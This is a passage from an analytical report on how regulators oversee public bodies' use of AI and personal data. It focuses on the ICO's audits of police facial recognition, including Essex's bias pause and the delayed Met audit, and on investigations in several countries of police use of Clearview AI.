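People who complain about a stopped payment seldom know a computer was involved, and a caseworker may log the complaint as being about inaccurate records. A single faulty model could cause forty such complaints, but no one would trace them to it without reading them together and asking the department how it made the decisions. The 12-a-month trigger suits a large department with a visible failure, but it would rarely pick up a small police force whose system wrongly flags one person every few weeks.

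Since 19 June 2026, every organisation has had to offer a way to complain about its use of personal data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). People who remain dissatisfied can then go to the ICO, so complaints now take a longer path to the regulator. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the ICO expects a significant increase in these escalated complaints. Some problems will get fixed sooner, but the department running a faulty system now sees the pattern first, and people who give up after its reply are not counted in the ICO's figures. If a scandal does break, the complaints that the regulator or the department had already logged are the place to look for failures.

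### Breach reports, journalists and campaigners

In Britain and the EU, a public body that discovers a personal data breach must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law defines a breach as a security failure in which somebody loses, alters or discloses data without authority. An employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may well have caused one. The Victorian regulator learned of the child protection worker's use of ChatGPT from the worker's department.

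A system that works as its owners intended is not a breach in this sense, even if it is unlawful. A police force that searches faces without a legal basis has no security incident to report, and neither does a welfare office whose risk score treats disabled claimants unfairly. Staff can also use a chatbot on their own phones, which leaves nothing in the office's logs. If a department with thousands of employees has never reported a chatbot incident, it probably has not looked for one.

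Journalists and campaigners can find AI systems that nobody has reported. Regulators in several countries learned how widely police were using Clearview AI only after reporters obtained the company's leaked client list. Outsiders are also quick. Electronic Frontiers Australia condemned the Western Australian trial the day after it began, more than two weeks before the regulator's statement. But leaks depend on luck, and a van covered in signs is easier to report on than a model that ranks tax returns for inspection. When a regulator first comments publicly on a system in reply to press enquiries, as happened in Perth, the formal routes have already failed.

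### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal information that no register requires public bodies to publish. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, obtained an internal fairness analysis of a machine-learning system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in claims for advance benefit payments. The department had found that the system picked out some groups more than others. But requesters need some idea of what to ask for. A department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, so it may refuse to list all the AI it uses.

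The case of Thomas Elsbury shows how the process works when a department resists. Elsbury, a tax adviser, suspected that staff at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, were using generative AI on companies' claims for research and development tax relief, and he asked HMRC about it in December 2023.

British public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply to a freedom of information request. They must say whether they hold the information and, as a separate duty, hand it over. Each duty has its own exemptions. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, saying that disclosure would make tax harder to assess or collect. Elsbury asked for an internal review, the usual next step, and HMRC stood by its refusal.

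He then complained to the ICO, which enforces freedom of information law as well as privacy law. The ICO can require a public body to explain itself and hand over the disputed documents, and it ends the case with a binding decision notice. While the complaint was open, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held any information, and the ICO accepted this.

Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the whole question. In August 2025 it ruled for him and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, though HMRC could still argue for withholding the contents. The tribunal found too little evidence that confirming or denying this would harm tax collection, and thought that refusing to answer would feed the suspicion that officials were using AI without permission. HMRC had also already admitted to holding the information, which made its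 later refusal to confirm this hard to defend.

It took Elsbury 20 months to get that far. The ICO handled the case poorly. It had wide powers under data protection law to ask HMRC what AI it was using and to see any impact assessment, but in its freedom-of-information role it decided only whether the public was entitled to an answer, and got that wrong. Having one office enforce both laws helps only if a dispute over records prompts the data protection staff to make their own enquiries.

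The freedom-of-information route is also under strain. Appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner, who enforces Scotland's separate freedom-of-information law, rose by 83 per cent in a year, from 593 to 1,084, according to the commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). The commissioner, David Hamilton, said that people using AI to help write their appeals had contributed to the rise. Many appeals had merit, since 77 per cent of his decisions went wholly or partly in the requester's favour. His office closed only 14 per cent more cases than the year before, and Hamilton warned that he could not provide adequate oversight without a modest increase in funding.

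Delay can start well before an appeal. The ICO has served the Metropolitan Police, on which Western Australia's police mainly modelled their trial, with a second enforcement notice over late replies to requests. A Londoner who asks how the force's cameras work may wait months to receive even a refusal they can challenge.

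## Auditing systems in use: police facial recognition in Britain

Once a regulator knows that a public body uses an AI system, it can audit how the body runs the system. The ICO audited police use of facial recognition, and between August 2025 and November 2026 it published findings on seven forces in England and Wales. Together, these forces used three kinds of system. Live facial recognition, the kind on trial in Perth, scans passers-by against a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in an image the police already have, such as a shop's CCTV footage, with a database of photographs. Operator-initiated facial recognition lets an officer point a phone at someone in the street and search for a match on the spot.

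### How an audit runs

The ICO audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police first. The forces agreed to the audit, though the ICO could have compelled it. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the auditors chose what to examine by analysing the risks in the forces' use of data. Such an analysis can draw on the ICO's intelligence, concerns that the force raises and problems common to policing. The ICO and the forces then agreed that the audit would cover live and retrospective searches. For each, the auditors would assess whether the use was necessary and proportionate, whether the design met expectations of fairness and accuracy, and whether the whole process complied with the law.

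The auditors read selected policies, interviewed selected staff in person and remotely, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the software. They then gave each area an assurance rating of high, reasonable, limited or very limited, to show how confident the ICO was that the force's procedures kept it within the law. South Wales and Gwent received "high" for both areas, and the ICO did not expect them to need significant further action.

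An overall rating can hide weaknesses. In the audit of retrospective searches, 64 per cent of the individual ratings were high and 30 per cent reasonable, but 3 per cent were limited and 3 per cent very limited. Ratings for the live system, which only South Wales used, were better, with 80 per cent high and none very limited.

When auditors find a weakness, they make a recommendation and give it a priority. An urgent recommendation addresses a "clear and immediate" risk to the force's ability to comply with the law. A high-priority one needs attention at the earliest opportunity, a medium one can take longer, and a low one improves something that already mostly works. South Wales and Gwent received 17 recommendations, two of them high-priority and none urgent. The improvements the ICO published were mainly about paperwork, such as recording consistently how long the police keep images and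 reviewing policies on time.

The force can accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation. It then usually writes an action plan that assigns each accepted recommendation to someone and sets a date, and the ICO later asks for evidence of progress. The recommendations are not binding. If a force ignores one and goes on to break the law, the ICO has to open an investigation or serve an enforcement notice.

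### What the auditors do not test

The ICO (2025) said when announcing the Welsh results that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". Auditors see the matching software at work, but they do not measure how often it makes mistakes or whether it makes more with some ethnic groups. They check whether the force has found this out and whether anyone senior acts on the findings. The ICO relies on whatever accuracy testing the police have commissioned.

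South Wales Police has a formal application process in which staff assess, before each live facial recognition deployment, whether it is necessary and proportionate. The ICO praised this process. Its praise is evidence that the force considers proportionality, but much weaker evidence about whether it is reasonable to scan a shopping street full of people to find a handful of suspects.

The ICO also treats newer uses more lightly. South Wales and Gwent were piloting handheld searches when its auditors visited, and it gave them informal feedback because it considered the pilot too young for formal recommendations. This was reasonable for a small experiment, but it meant that the forces did not have to accept or reject any recommendations on handheld searches when changes would have been easiest.

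The ICO warns that an audit is a snapshot in time and that a rating may not be a comprehensive assessment of compliance. It also advises against comparing one force's report with another's, because it tailors each audit to the force. It does not claim that a "high" rating proves facial recognition is safe.

### Five audits, six forces

The ICO next audited Essex and Leicestershire police, both by consent (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026; ICO, *Leicestershire Police*, 2026). In March 2026, West Yorkshire's audit was still under way and Greater Manchester's was due in April (ICO, *AI and biometrics strategy update*, 2026). On 18 August the ICO summarised the results in *Facial recognition in law enforcement*. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations across the five audited forces, which accepted or partly accepted all of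 them.

That list has six forces, however. Five is almost certainly the number of audits, because the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police* (2025) treats the two forces as one. The 107 recommendations therefore came from five audits of six forces, and do not include any for the Metropolitan Police, whose results came out three months later. The joint Welsh audit made 17 recommendations, so the other four averaged 22.5 each.

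The ICO found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". Staff did not always understand their roles, and forces needed clearer senior oversight and better records of what personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. The ICO also found more serious shortcomings. It told forces to make sure that the images they used in retrospective searches came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long, to check that their systems were accurate, and to take steps against bias.

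*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. One likely reason is that campaigners and journalists watch live deployments closely and claimants challenge the policy in court, so forces have had to write careful rules. Officers run retrospective searches at a desk, and the person they search for may never find out.

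Weak record-keeping can last for years out of public view, as it did in Leicestershire. The force began trialling retrospective searches in 2015 and had never used live facial recognition. More than ten years later, the ICO recommended that the force's facial recognition policy document how it used the Police National Database, which holds records and custody photographs shared between forces, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The ICO also recommended proper technical training for the force's data protection staff, who are supposed to spot such gaps. The force still received a "reasonable" rating.

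### Essex: a pause before the audit

The most important decision about facial recognition in any of these forces was made before the auditors arrived. Essex Police had used live facial recognition since August 2024, with software from Corsight, an Israeli company. In May 2025 the press reported that the force's equality assessment relied on tests of different software. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, had obtained the assessment through a freedom-of-information request and pointed out that Essex had taken its planned setting from a test of the NEC software used in London and South Wales.

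Essex Police had also commissioned criminologists at the University of Cambridge to test the system. They sent 188 actors, some of them on a watchlist, past police cameras in Chelmsford and recorded which of them the system recognised. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. The force stopped its live deployments, the last of which took place on 26 August 2025. The ICO carried out its audit that November.

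Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* later attributed the pause to the ICO's audit. The force attributes it to the Cambridge findings, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) agrees that Essex had paused before the audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The audit therefore did not cause the pause, but its summary made the pause public in March 2026, almost seven months after the last deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The ICO rated the force "reasonable" on live facial recognition and "high" on retrospective searches, and told it to reduce the risks before starting again.

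By then Essex had a second study, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. *Notes of the Data Ethics Committee (DEC) meeting* (2025), published by ecda, the county's data analytics partnership, record that the Home Office had recommended it. The two studies seem to contradict each other.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford | The software processed footage from an earlier test of NEC's software |
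| People on the watchlist whom the system recognised | 50.7% | 89% |
| False alerts | Extremely rare | 1 in 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000; 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 |
| Differences between groups | Men recognised more often than women; Black participants significantly more often than others | 94% of Black men and 86% of white men recognised, a gap the laboratory did not find statistically significant |

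Much of the gap between 50.7 and 89 per cent probably arises because the teams tested different things. NPL reused the footage and method from its earlier test, which is the right way to compare products. The Cambridge team tested Essex's whole set-up in a real street, including where officers put the cameras and how people walked past them. Both studies found that the surroundings affected performance. The 89 per cent figure is more useful to a council deciding which software to buy, and the 50.7 per cent figure to someone who wants to know what the vans in Chelmsford achieved.

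The studies disagree less about bias than the force implied. Both found that Black men were the most likely to be recognised. An Essex spokesperson said the second study had found no statistically relevant bias. But a result that is not statistically significant is one that chance could plausibly explain, and a small test can easily miss a real difference. If NPL had tested 100 Black men and 100 white men, a gap between 94 and 86 per cent would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 200 in each group, the same gap would be clearly significant.

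This difference affects people on the watchlist. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black, and that this deserved further investigation. If the watchlist also contains too many Black people for some other reason, the two effects add up. Neither study found that the system wrongly flagged Black passers-by more often, and Essex stresses that wrongful alerts have been the main national worry.

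Essex Police does not normally check for bias that comes from who is on its watchlists. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force explains that it collects demographic data on its watchlists only for specific analyses, because it chooses names using crime data and intelligence. That reason is weak, since past policing shapes both. In March 2026 the ICO told all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlist.

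The dispute also concerned the threshold, the minimum score a comparison must reach before the software alerts officers. Raising it produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, and can widen or narrow the gap between groups. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised Essex not to go above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need. By NPL's figures, lowering the threshold to 51 would have let the software recognise 1.7 per cent more people but raised the share of false alerts by 0.23 per cent. Taylor thought this was not necessarily worth it. Essex kept 55, the setting at which Cambridge had found the disparity.

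Essex had made other changes, including to its policies and procedures, and said that Corsight had made progress in reducing the disparity. It had also reviewed its earlier deployments and found no sign of unequal outcomes after an alert, a stop or an arrest. Essex listed those it had consulted as Taylor, the national police lead on facial recognition and the county's data ethics committee, which warned it against favouring one report over the other. Essex did not list the ICO.

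Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces. The lack of false matches is good for passers-by, but these figures don't measure whether the system still recognises some wanted people more readily than others, which was the reason for the pause. Finding out would require repeating the Cambridge test with the updated software.

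### Bias in the national database

In late November 2025 the ICO learned of bias in software used by police forces across the country. In December the Home Office published a National Physical Laboratory report on the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. In a limited set of circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups among the possible matches shown to officers looking for a suspect.

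In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the regulator had been told of the problem only the week before. She called this "disappointing" given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO asked for "urgent clarity" so that it could decide what to do next.

The remedy came from the Home Office, which had already bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in operational use early in 2026. Independent testers found that the algorithm could run without significant differences between groups. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of the manual checks meant to stop a biased result from influencing an investigation. By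 March 2026 the ICO described itself as in "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office about the problem and its wider implications, but it mentioned no order or formal investigation in its account of that dialogue.

This case shows a structural limit of auditing one force at a time. In August 2025 the ICO had rated retrospective searching in South Wales and Gwent "high", and the improvements it published for those searches concerned documents. Its auditors may never have looked at searches of the national database. But even a thorough auditor would have struggled to find the fault by examining a force, because the force had neither chosen nor tested the software. The auditor would have needed to go to the Home Office, which held the evidence.

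### The Metropolitan Police

The Met was the most important force in the series. It scanned over 3 million people with live facial recognition in the year to autumn 2025, according to Big Brother Watch (2025), which was responding to the force's annual report. In August 2025 the ICO named the Met as one of the forces it would audit next. It planned the audit for October but agreed to postpone it at the Met's request.

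The ICO published its findings on the Met on 20 November 2026, 13 months later than planned. It gave the force "reasonable" ratings and made 29 recommendations. Eighteen concerned retrospective searches, including all three that the ICO marked as urgent. The Met's worst problems were therefore in these searches, which the public cannot see and which were also the weaker area across the earlier audits taken together.

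The Met kept using live facial recognition while the audit was delayed. If it kept up its earlier pace, it scanned well over 3 million more faces between the audit's planned date and its publication. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, the force mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed them, and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force then decided to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In April the High Court upheld the Met's policy on live facial recognition, seven months before the public could read how auditors had rated its practice.

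On the day the ICO published the audit, the Met's handheld system, which the audit had not assessed, was also in the news. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that 100 officers were trying it out on London's streets, and objected that it let them scan people's faces without their consent.

The number of faces scanned is a slightly misleading measure of the harm the delay did, because the urgent recommendations were about retrospective searches. The stronger complaint is that, unless the three problems with those searches arose after October 2025, the Met ran the risks for up to another year before the regulator could tell it to deal with them. The delay also kept the Met out of the ICO's August report, which was supposed to share the lessons of the whole series with every force. The ICO had said in 2025 that it would publish that report after the series ended.

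### What consent buys and what it costs

The ICO defends audits by consent as a constructive way to help forces improve, and says that the forces it audited were willing to engage and make changes. It says that it intends its recommendations for all forces using facial recognition, including those it did not audit. It is working with the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces of England and Wales, to spread the findings, and is sharing them with the police in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

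An auditor who arrives by agreement probably hears more from staff, for the same reason that managers took Braithwaite's friendly inspectors aside. Agreement also avoids legal fights over access, which take months. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part, though a force can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and "partly" may mean anything from most of a recommendation to very little of it.

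Critics argue that a force which can refuse an audit can also choose when it happens and what it covers. The Met's delayed audit proves them right about timing. A short delay can have an innocent explanation, such as a key member of staff being away. But the regulator gave up a lot for goodwill when it let the country's largest force put off an audit in which it then found three urgent problems. It could have set a new date within a few months and served an assessment notice if the Met had missed it. That would still have left room for cooperation, and it would have shown the forces that kept to their audit dates that those dates were binding.

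The complaint about scope is weaker. The ICO bases the scope on its own analysis of the risks, and in South Wales it covered both of the force's established uses of facial recognition. The gaps that matter come more from the ICO's method than from police resistance. It did not test the software, it treated handheld pilots lightly, and it audited forces one by one although the fault was in a national system. Since February 2026 it has been able to require a report from an outside expert, which could make up for the lack of testing. The ICO can ask for a test like Cambridge's in every force that scans crowds without waiting for the separate biometrics watchdog the government plans.

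Outsiders can't easily judge how far the audits spread good practice, because the ICO publishes only summaries. Computer Weekly complained that the first summary gave few specifics about the recommendations beyond their priority and the type of system. The ICO refused a request for the full Welsh report (ICO, 2025). In response to another request, for a year of its correspondence with the Met about facial recognition, it released only part (ICO, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full audit might describe police methods or security weaknesses. But knowing that a neighbouring force received four medium-priority recommendations does little to help another police force, or a councillor deciding whether to support a new camera van.

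The ICO could make its audits more useful, without any new law, by publishing what each force had done about its recommendations a year after the audit. It already records whether a force accepted each recommendation, so the extra work would mostly be checking whether the force acted on it. The ICO could start with the Met's three urgent recommendations.

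## Investigating suspected misuse: police use of Clearview AI in several countries

Audits by consent suit public bodies that are open about what they do. When a regulator suspects that a body has already broken the law, it has to establish the facts, which the body's own headquarters may not know. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators in Canada, Sweden, Finland, Australia and Belgium investigated their national police over the use of a face-search service from the American company Clearview AI. Officers in all five countries had started using it within a few months of one another, so the cases allow a comparison of the regulators' powers on nearly the same facts.

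### The product and the leak

When an officer uploads a photograph, Clearview's software measures the face, compares it with the company's collection of pictures from social media and other websites, and shows similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may give a name, an employer or a home town. The collection held more than three billion images in 2021. It now holds 60 billion, according to the headline of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*.

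Police could use Clearview AI without a contract. The company offered free 30-day trials and, at sign-up, asked only for confirmation from the officer's manager. A unit could therefore start searching without its force's lawyers or procurement staff knowing.

A *New York Times* investigation made Clearview AI widely known in January 2020 (Canadian Civil Liberties Association [CCLA], 2021). In February, someone stole the company's client list, and BuzzFeed News used leaked records to report which police forces had accounts.

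### Getting a true answer

On 29 January 2020 Canada's Privacy Commissioner asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, whether it used Clearview. The RCMP said that it did not, but it had bought two licences in October 2019 and its officers had opened 17 free accounts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) explains that the force's privacy staff had consulted internal technical experts, none of whom knew about the accounts, which were spread over five divisions. The RCMP corrected its answer after news that Clearview's client list had been stolen.

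The RCMP then struggled to say what its officers had searched for. In May 2020 it reported 78 uses, but Clearview had recorded 521 searches from RCMP accounts. The force explained that one "use" could cover several searches for the same person, for example using pictures of a child at different ages. The regulator thought this possible but did not accept that it explained the searches. Only about 6 per cent of the searches seemed linked to identifying victims of child abuse, which the RCMP had given as its main purpose, and about 85 per cent remained unexplained.

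Belgium has a separate information regulator for its police, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière (COC). In March 2020 it asked a police committee whether any force used or was testing facial recognition. Eleven weeks later the police replied that the federal police, as an organisation, knew of no such use. The COC believed this and repeated the denial to journalists who asked.

In August 2021 BuzzFeed reported that the Belgian federal police had run between 101 and 500 Clearview AI searches. This time the COC sent nine specific requests, including for contracts, dates and case numbers, and interviewed two officers. The officers, from a child-abuse unit, had received trial licences at a meeting of Europol, the EU's police agency, in October 2019. Their directorate had been informed of this in writing on 7 November 2019, six months before the denial. Frank Schuermans of the COC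 told parliament that this concealment, deliberate or not, troubled the regulator more than the searches (Chanson, 2022, *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*). The head of the federal police blamed a combination of circumstances.

The COC found out the truth in 2021 with its existing powers, by asking for documents instead of accepting a summary from people who had not used the tool. It might have done so sooner with help from another regulator. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees Europol, issued an opinion on Europol's use of Clearview in March 2021 but did not tell the COC about it until November.

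Police in Australia gave wrong answers too. In January 2020 the Australian Federal Police (AFP) denied to the press that it used Clearview. In February it refused three freedom-of-information requests because it had found no relevant information. barnoldlaw's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a legal blog that reproduces much of the regulator's decision, reports that the AFP had no access logs and had not kept the image for many uploads. iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI* reported that the OAIC issued a compulsory notice to produce documents. The notice could not recover records that the AFP had never made.

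In Finland, the National Police Board learned from BuzzFeed that a unit of the National Bureau of Investigation had tried Clearview more than a year earlier. The bureau identified the incident on 8 April 2021, and the Board reported it to the regulator as a data breach the next day.

Several of these denials were probably honest, because headquarters did not know what a small unit had tried. A regulator should therefore treat a denial as provisional and check it against the supplier's records. In the Canadian case, only Clearview's count showed how much the RCMP had left out.

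### What exactly was illegal

All five regulators found against the police, but they objected to different things. Canada's finding was the most far-reaching. Section 4 of the federal *Privacy Act* lets a public body collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the body's programmes or activities. The Commissioner, Daniel Therrien, reasoned that a police programme can include only lawful activity. His office and three provincial regulators had ruled in February 2021 that Clearview collected its images unlawfully because it had not asked for consent. He therefore concluded that the RCMP could not lawfully collect them from Clearview.

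The RCMP disputed this, saying that section 4 does not expressly require a body to check whether its supplier obeys the law, and that the force lacked the expertise to judge. It accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" might matter, but saw none here. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available.

The RCMP's reading fits the wording of section 4 better, since the section does not mention suppliers, but Therrien's argument is stronger on the consequences. If the RCMP were right, a department could buy information that a company had no right to gather, and the company would profit from gathering it. Therrien could not impose his reading, so he asked Parliament to write the duty into the Act.

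Australia's finding was much narrower. According to OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021), the AFP broke a rule that requires federal agencies to carry out an impact assessment for every project with a high privacy risk, and it lacked the systems to make sure staff complied. Officers had informally judged the risks manageable in a limited trial and less important than finding abused children quickly. The Commissioner, Angelene Falk, rejected that defence. But on her reasoning the main fault was the missing assessment, so a force that had written a good one might have avoided the finding. She did add that some projects carry such serious privacy risks that they should not go ahead.

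*Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, a notice from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), reports that the police breached the Criminal Data Act, the law on how Swedish police handle personal data. Several employees had used Clearview without authorisation, and the police had not made the checks that the law requires beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app*.

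In Finland the unit had acted without the National Police Board's approval and had not found out how long Clearview would keep the images or whether it might pass them on. EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021), a summary of the ruling, says that the regulator nonetheless held the Board responsible, because the Board should have made sure that officers knew the rules. This is a useful precedent for AI tools that staff adopt on their own, since senior officials who could plead ignorance would have a reason not to ask what their staff were using.

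The COC found that the Belgian police had no legal basis for using Clearview. The interior minister had already conceded this in parliament in October 2021.

In Finland, Australia and Belgium, the officers were working on child sexual abuse, among the most sympathetic uses of the tool, but the regulators still required legal authority. The Belgian officers ran 78 searches, by Clearview's count, and none produced a useful result in a Belgian investigation. That is too few searches to judge the tool, but the lack of results weakens the claim that the officers had no time for a legal check.

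### What the powers changed

The regulators differed most in what they could do after reaching a finding. Canada's could only make recommendations. The others could give orders, and Sweden's could also fine the police. The table compares the four rulings from 2021.

| | Canada | Sweden | Finland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Recommendations, June | Fine of SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) and orders, February | Reprimand and orders, September | Binding determination, December |
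| Time from first use to decision | 20 months | About 16 months | About a year and a half | 25 months |
| Time from last use to decision | 11 months | 11 months | About a year and a half | 23 months |
| People whose faces police uploaded | Recommendations did not cover notifying them | Police must notify them where secrecy rules allow, and try to have the data erased | Police must notify those they can identify, and ask Clearview to erase the data | Orders did not cover notifying them |
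| Reform inside the force | Training, a tracking system and new checks within 12 months, all agreed | More training, ordered | None ordered | Independent assessor and updated training, ordered |

Regulators' power to give orders made the clearest difference to the people in the photographs. In Sweden and Finland, regulators ordered the police to try to notify these people and get their data erased. The remedy was still partial, because the Swedish regulator could not establish what Clearview had done with the images.

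The regulators' decisions did not stop any searches, because all four forces had already stopped. The AFP's trial ended the day after a news article carried the force's denial. Clearview closed the Belgian officers' accounts in February 2020 on its own initiative. Regulators with stronger powers did not decide faster, and the one that could only make recommendations obtained the longest list of promised reforms. The RCMP accepted all of these reforms but maintained that it had broken no law. A force under heavy press coverage may find it easy to agree to reforms that nobody can enforce.

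The lack of power mattered earlier, while officers were still using Clearview. In 2020 Therrien's office recommended that the RCMP stop using it until the investigation ended. The force replied that it would keep using the service in its child exploitation centre and in emergencies. In March it told its divisions to restrict searches to those purposes and get senior approval. It lost the service only in July. The regulator with the least power over the police had ended their use of Clearview by putting pressure on the supplier, which left Canada in response to the regulators' investigation of the company.

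Five cases cannot support much more than this, because the countries differ in their laws, their regulators' powers and how heavily officers used the tool. The same leak exposed all the forces, so the comparison cannot show which regulator is best at discovering misuse on its own. The publicity was similar everywhere and could alone explain why the forces stopped using the tool and promised reforms. The fine in Sweden may also have deterred other Swedish agencies from trying such tools, but a case about the police would not show this.

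Police in Victoria, Queensland and South Australia also used Clearview in free trials, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*, but state forces were outside Falk's remit.

### Whether the change lasted

The RCMP had begun to reform before the ruling, launching a National Technology Onboarding Program in March 2021 to identify and assess new investigative tools before officers use them. It also promised to examine whether its suppliers complied with Canadian privacy law. In February 2024, however, Therrien's successor, Philippe Dufresne, reported to Parliament that the force had not done enough to check that other suppliers of tools for searching social media and other online sources had gathered their data lawfully. The RCMP had changed its procedures but seems not to have fully accepted this duty, which it disputed in 2021.

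The AFP's later actions are better documented than its earlier ones. After the trial, it restricted the use of free software and gave one person in its child-exploitation centre the job of evaluating similar tools. Falk was not convinced, because the AFP had not given her details of how its approval process had changed or any update on its training. She ordered it to hire an independent assessor, who would report to her office on the remaining weaknesses, and to make any changes the assessor recommended.

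In 2023 Guardian Australia reporter Ariel Bogle used freedom-of-information law to obtain records of connections from the AFP's network to two other face-search websites. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reports 742 connections to PimEyes and 35 to FaceCheck.ID between January and August, though a connection is not necessarily a search. The AFP traced about 41 users, of whom 27 had only been browsing or doing research. Three had potentially used the sites in active investigations, on around ten occasions.

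The numbers are small, and the AFP told senators that it had not endorsed either site. But officers had again tried a face-search service on the open web without headquarters knowing, which Falk's order was meant to prevent. The AFP said that it had been "surprised" and had learned of the visits only while answering the request. The binding order and outside assessor had not given it a way to see what its staff were doing.

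Network records revealed police use of Clearview AI. These records do not depend on what officers remember or choose to report, and an information regulator can demand them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner could ask every federal agency with investigators for a yearly record of its connections to a short list of face-search sites. It would learn more from these records than it did from the Australian Federal Police's first answers in 2020.

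### Going after the supplier

A regulator can also try to remove the tool from the market. In 2021 the OAIC ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and to destroy those it held. The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million, according to NCPDP's *Administrative fine of €30.5 million imposed by Dutch Supervisory Authority on Clearview*. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data about people in Britain.

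Clearview has fought the British case for years, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The reach of British law over a foreign company depends partly on whether the company monitors people's behaviour. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues its service does not do this, and that a deletion order could end its business. The company also cites its work for foreign police forces in its defence. The campaign group Privacy International says that this work does not exempt the company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

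These cases have limited where Clearview sells more than what it collects. The company left the Canadian market and says it stopped serving Australian police soon after the OAIC began investigating, but its database has meanwhile grown roughly twentyfold. Other companies also still offer face search. Since February 2025 EU law has banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, but *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) found that PimEyes still sells subscriptions in Germany. Germany did not appoint an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026, and the one it chose, the federal network agency, declined to say whether it was investigating. Regulators need to oversee the police as well as the suppliers as long as officers can reach such sites from work computers.

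### Austria, 2026

A more recent case concerned police searches of the state's own photographs. In March 2023 Vienna police photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his picture with a central police database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned of the search by exercising his legal right to ask what data the police held about him, and the digital rights group epicenter.works took his complaint to Austria's data protection authority.

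The Austrian police relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which allows them, in general terms, to compare identification data. Parliament wrote it with fingerprint records in mind. The complaint argued that EU law requires a clear and precise legal basis for processing sensitive data, and that the safeguards must be in legislation rather than internal police rules. The data protection authority agreed on both points, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* (July 2026).

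The group concludes that every police face search since 2020 that relied only on that law was illegal. The group represented the complainant, and the authority ruled on one man's case, but the inference is sound because the defect is in the law itself. The interior ministry had dismissed the same objection for years in replies to members of parliament. A regulator upheld it six years after the first use of the technology and more than three years after the protest.

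This ruling has a wider effect than the Clearview decisions, which dealt with a few officers and a tool their forces had already stopped using. Austria's police were routinely using face search with the ministry's support. They can lawfully continue only if parliament passes a law that sets limits and safeguards. epicenter.works has called for the searches to stop and for a full account of how they went on for so long.

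## Ordering a public body to stop or change

A public body may be free to carry on much as before even after a regulator finds that it broke the law. To make the body act, the regulator has to issue a compliance notice. In Victoria, the notice must state the steps the body has to take and the time limit for taking them. It deals only with future conduct, so it does not punish the body or compensate anyone the body harmed.

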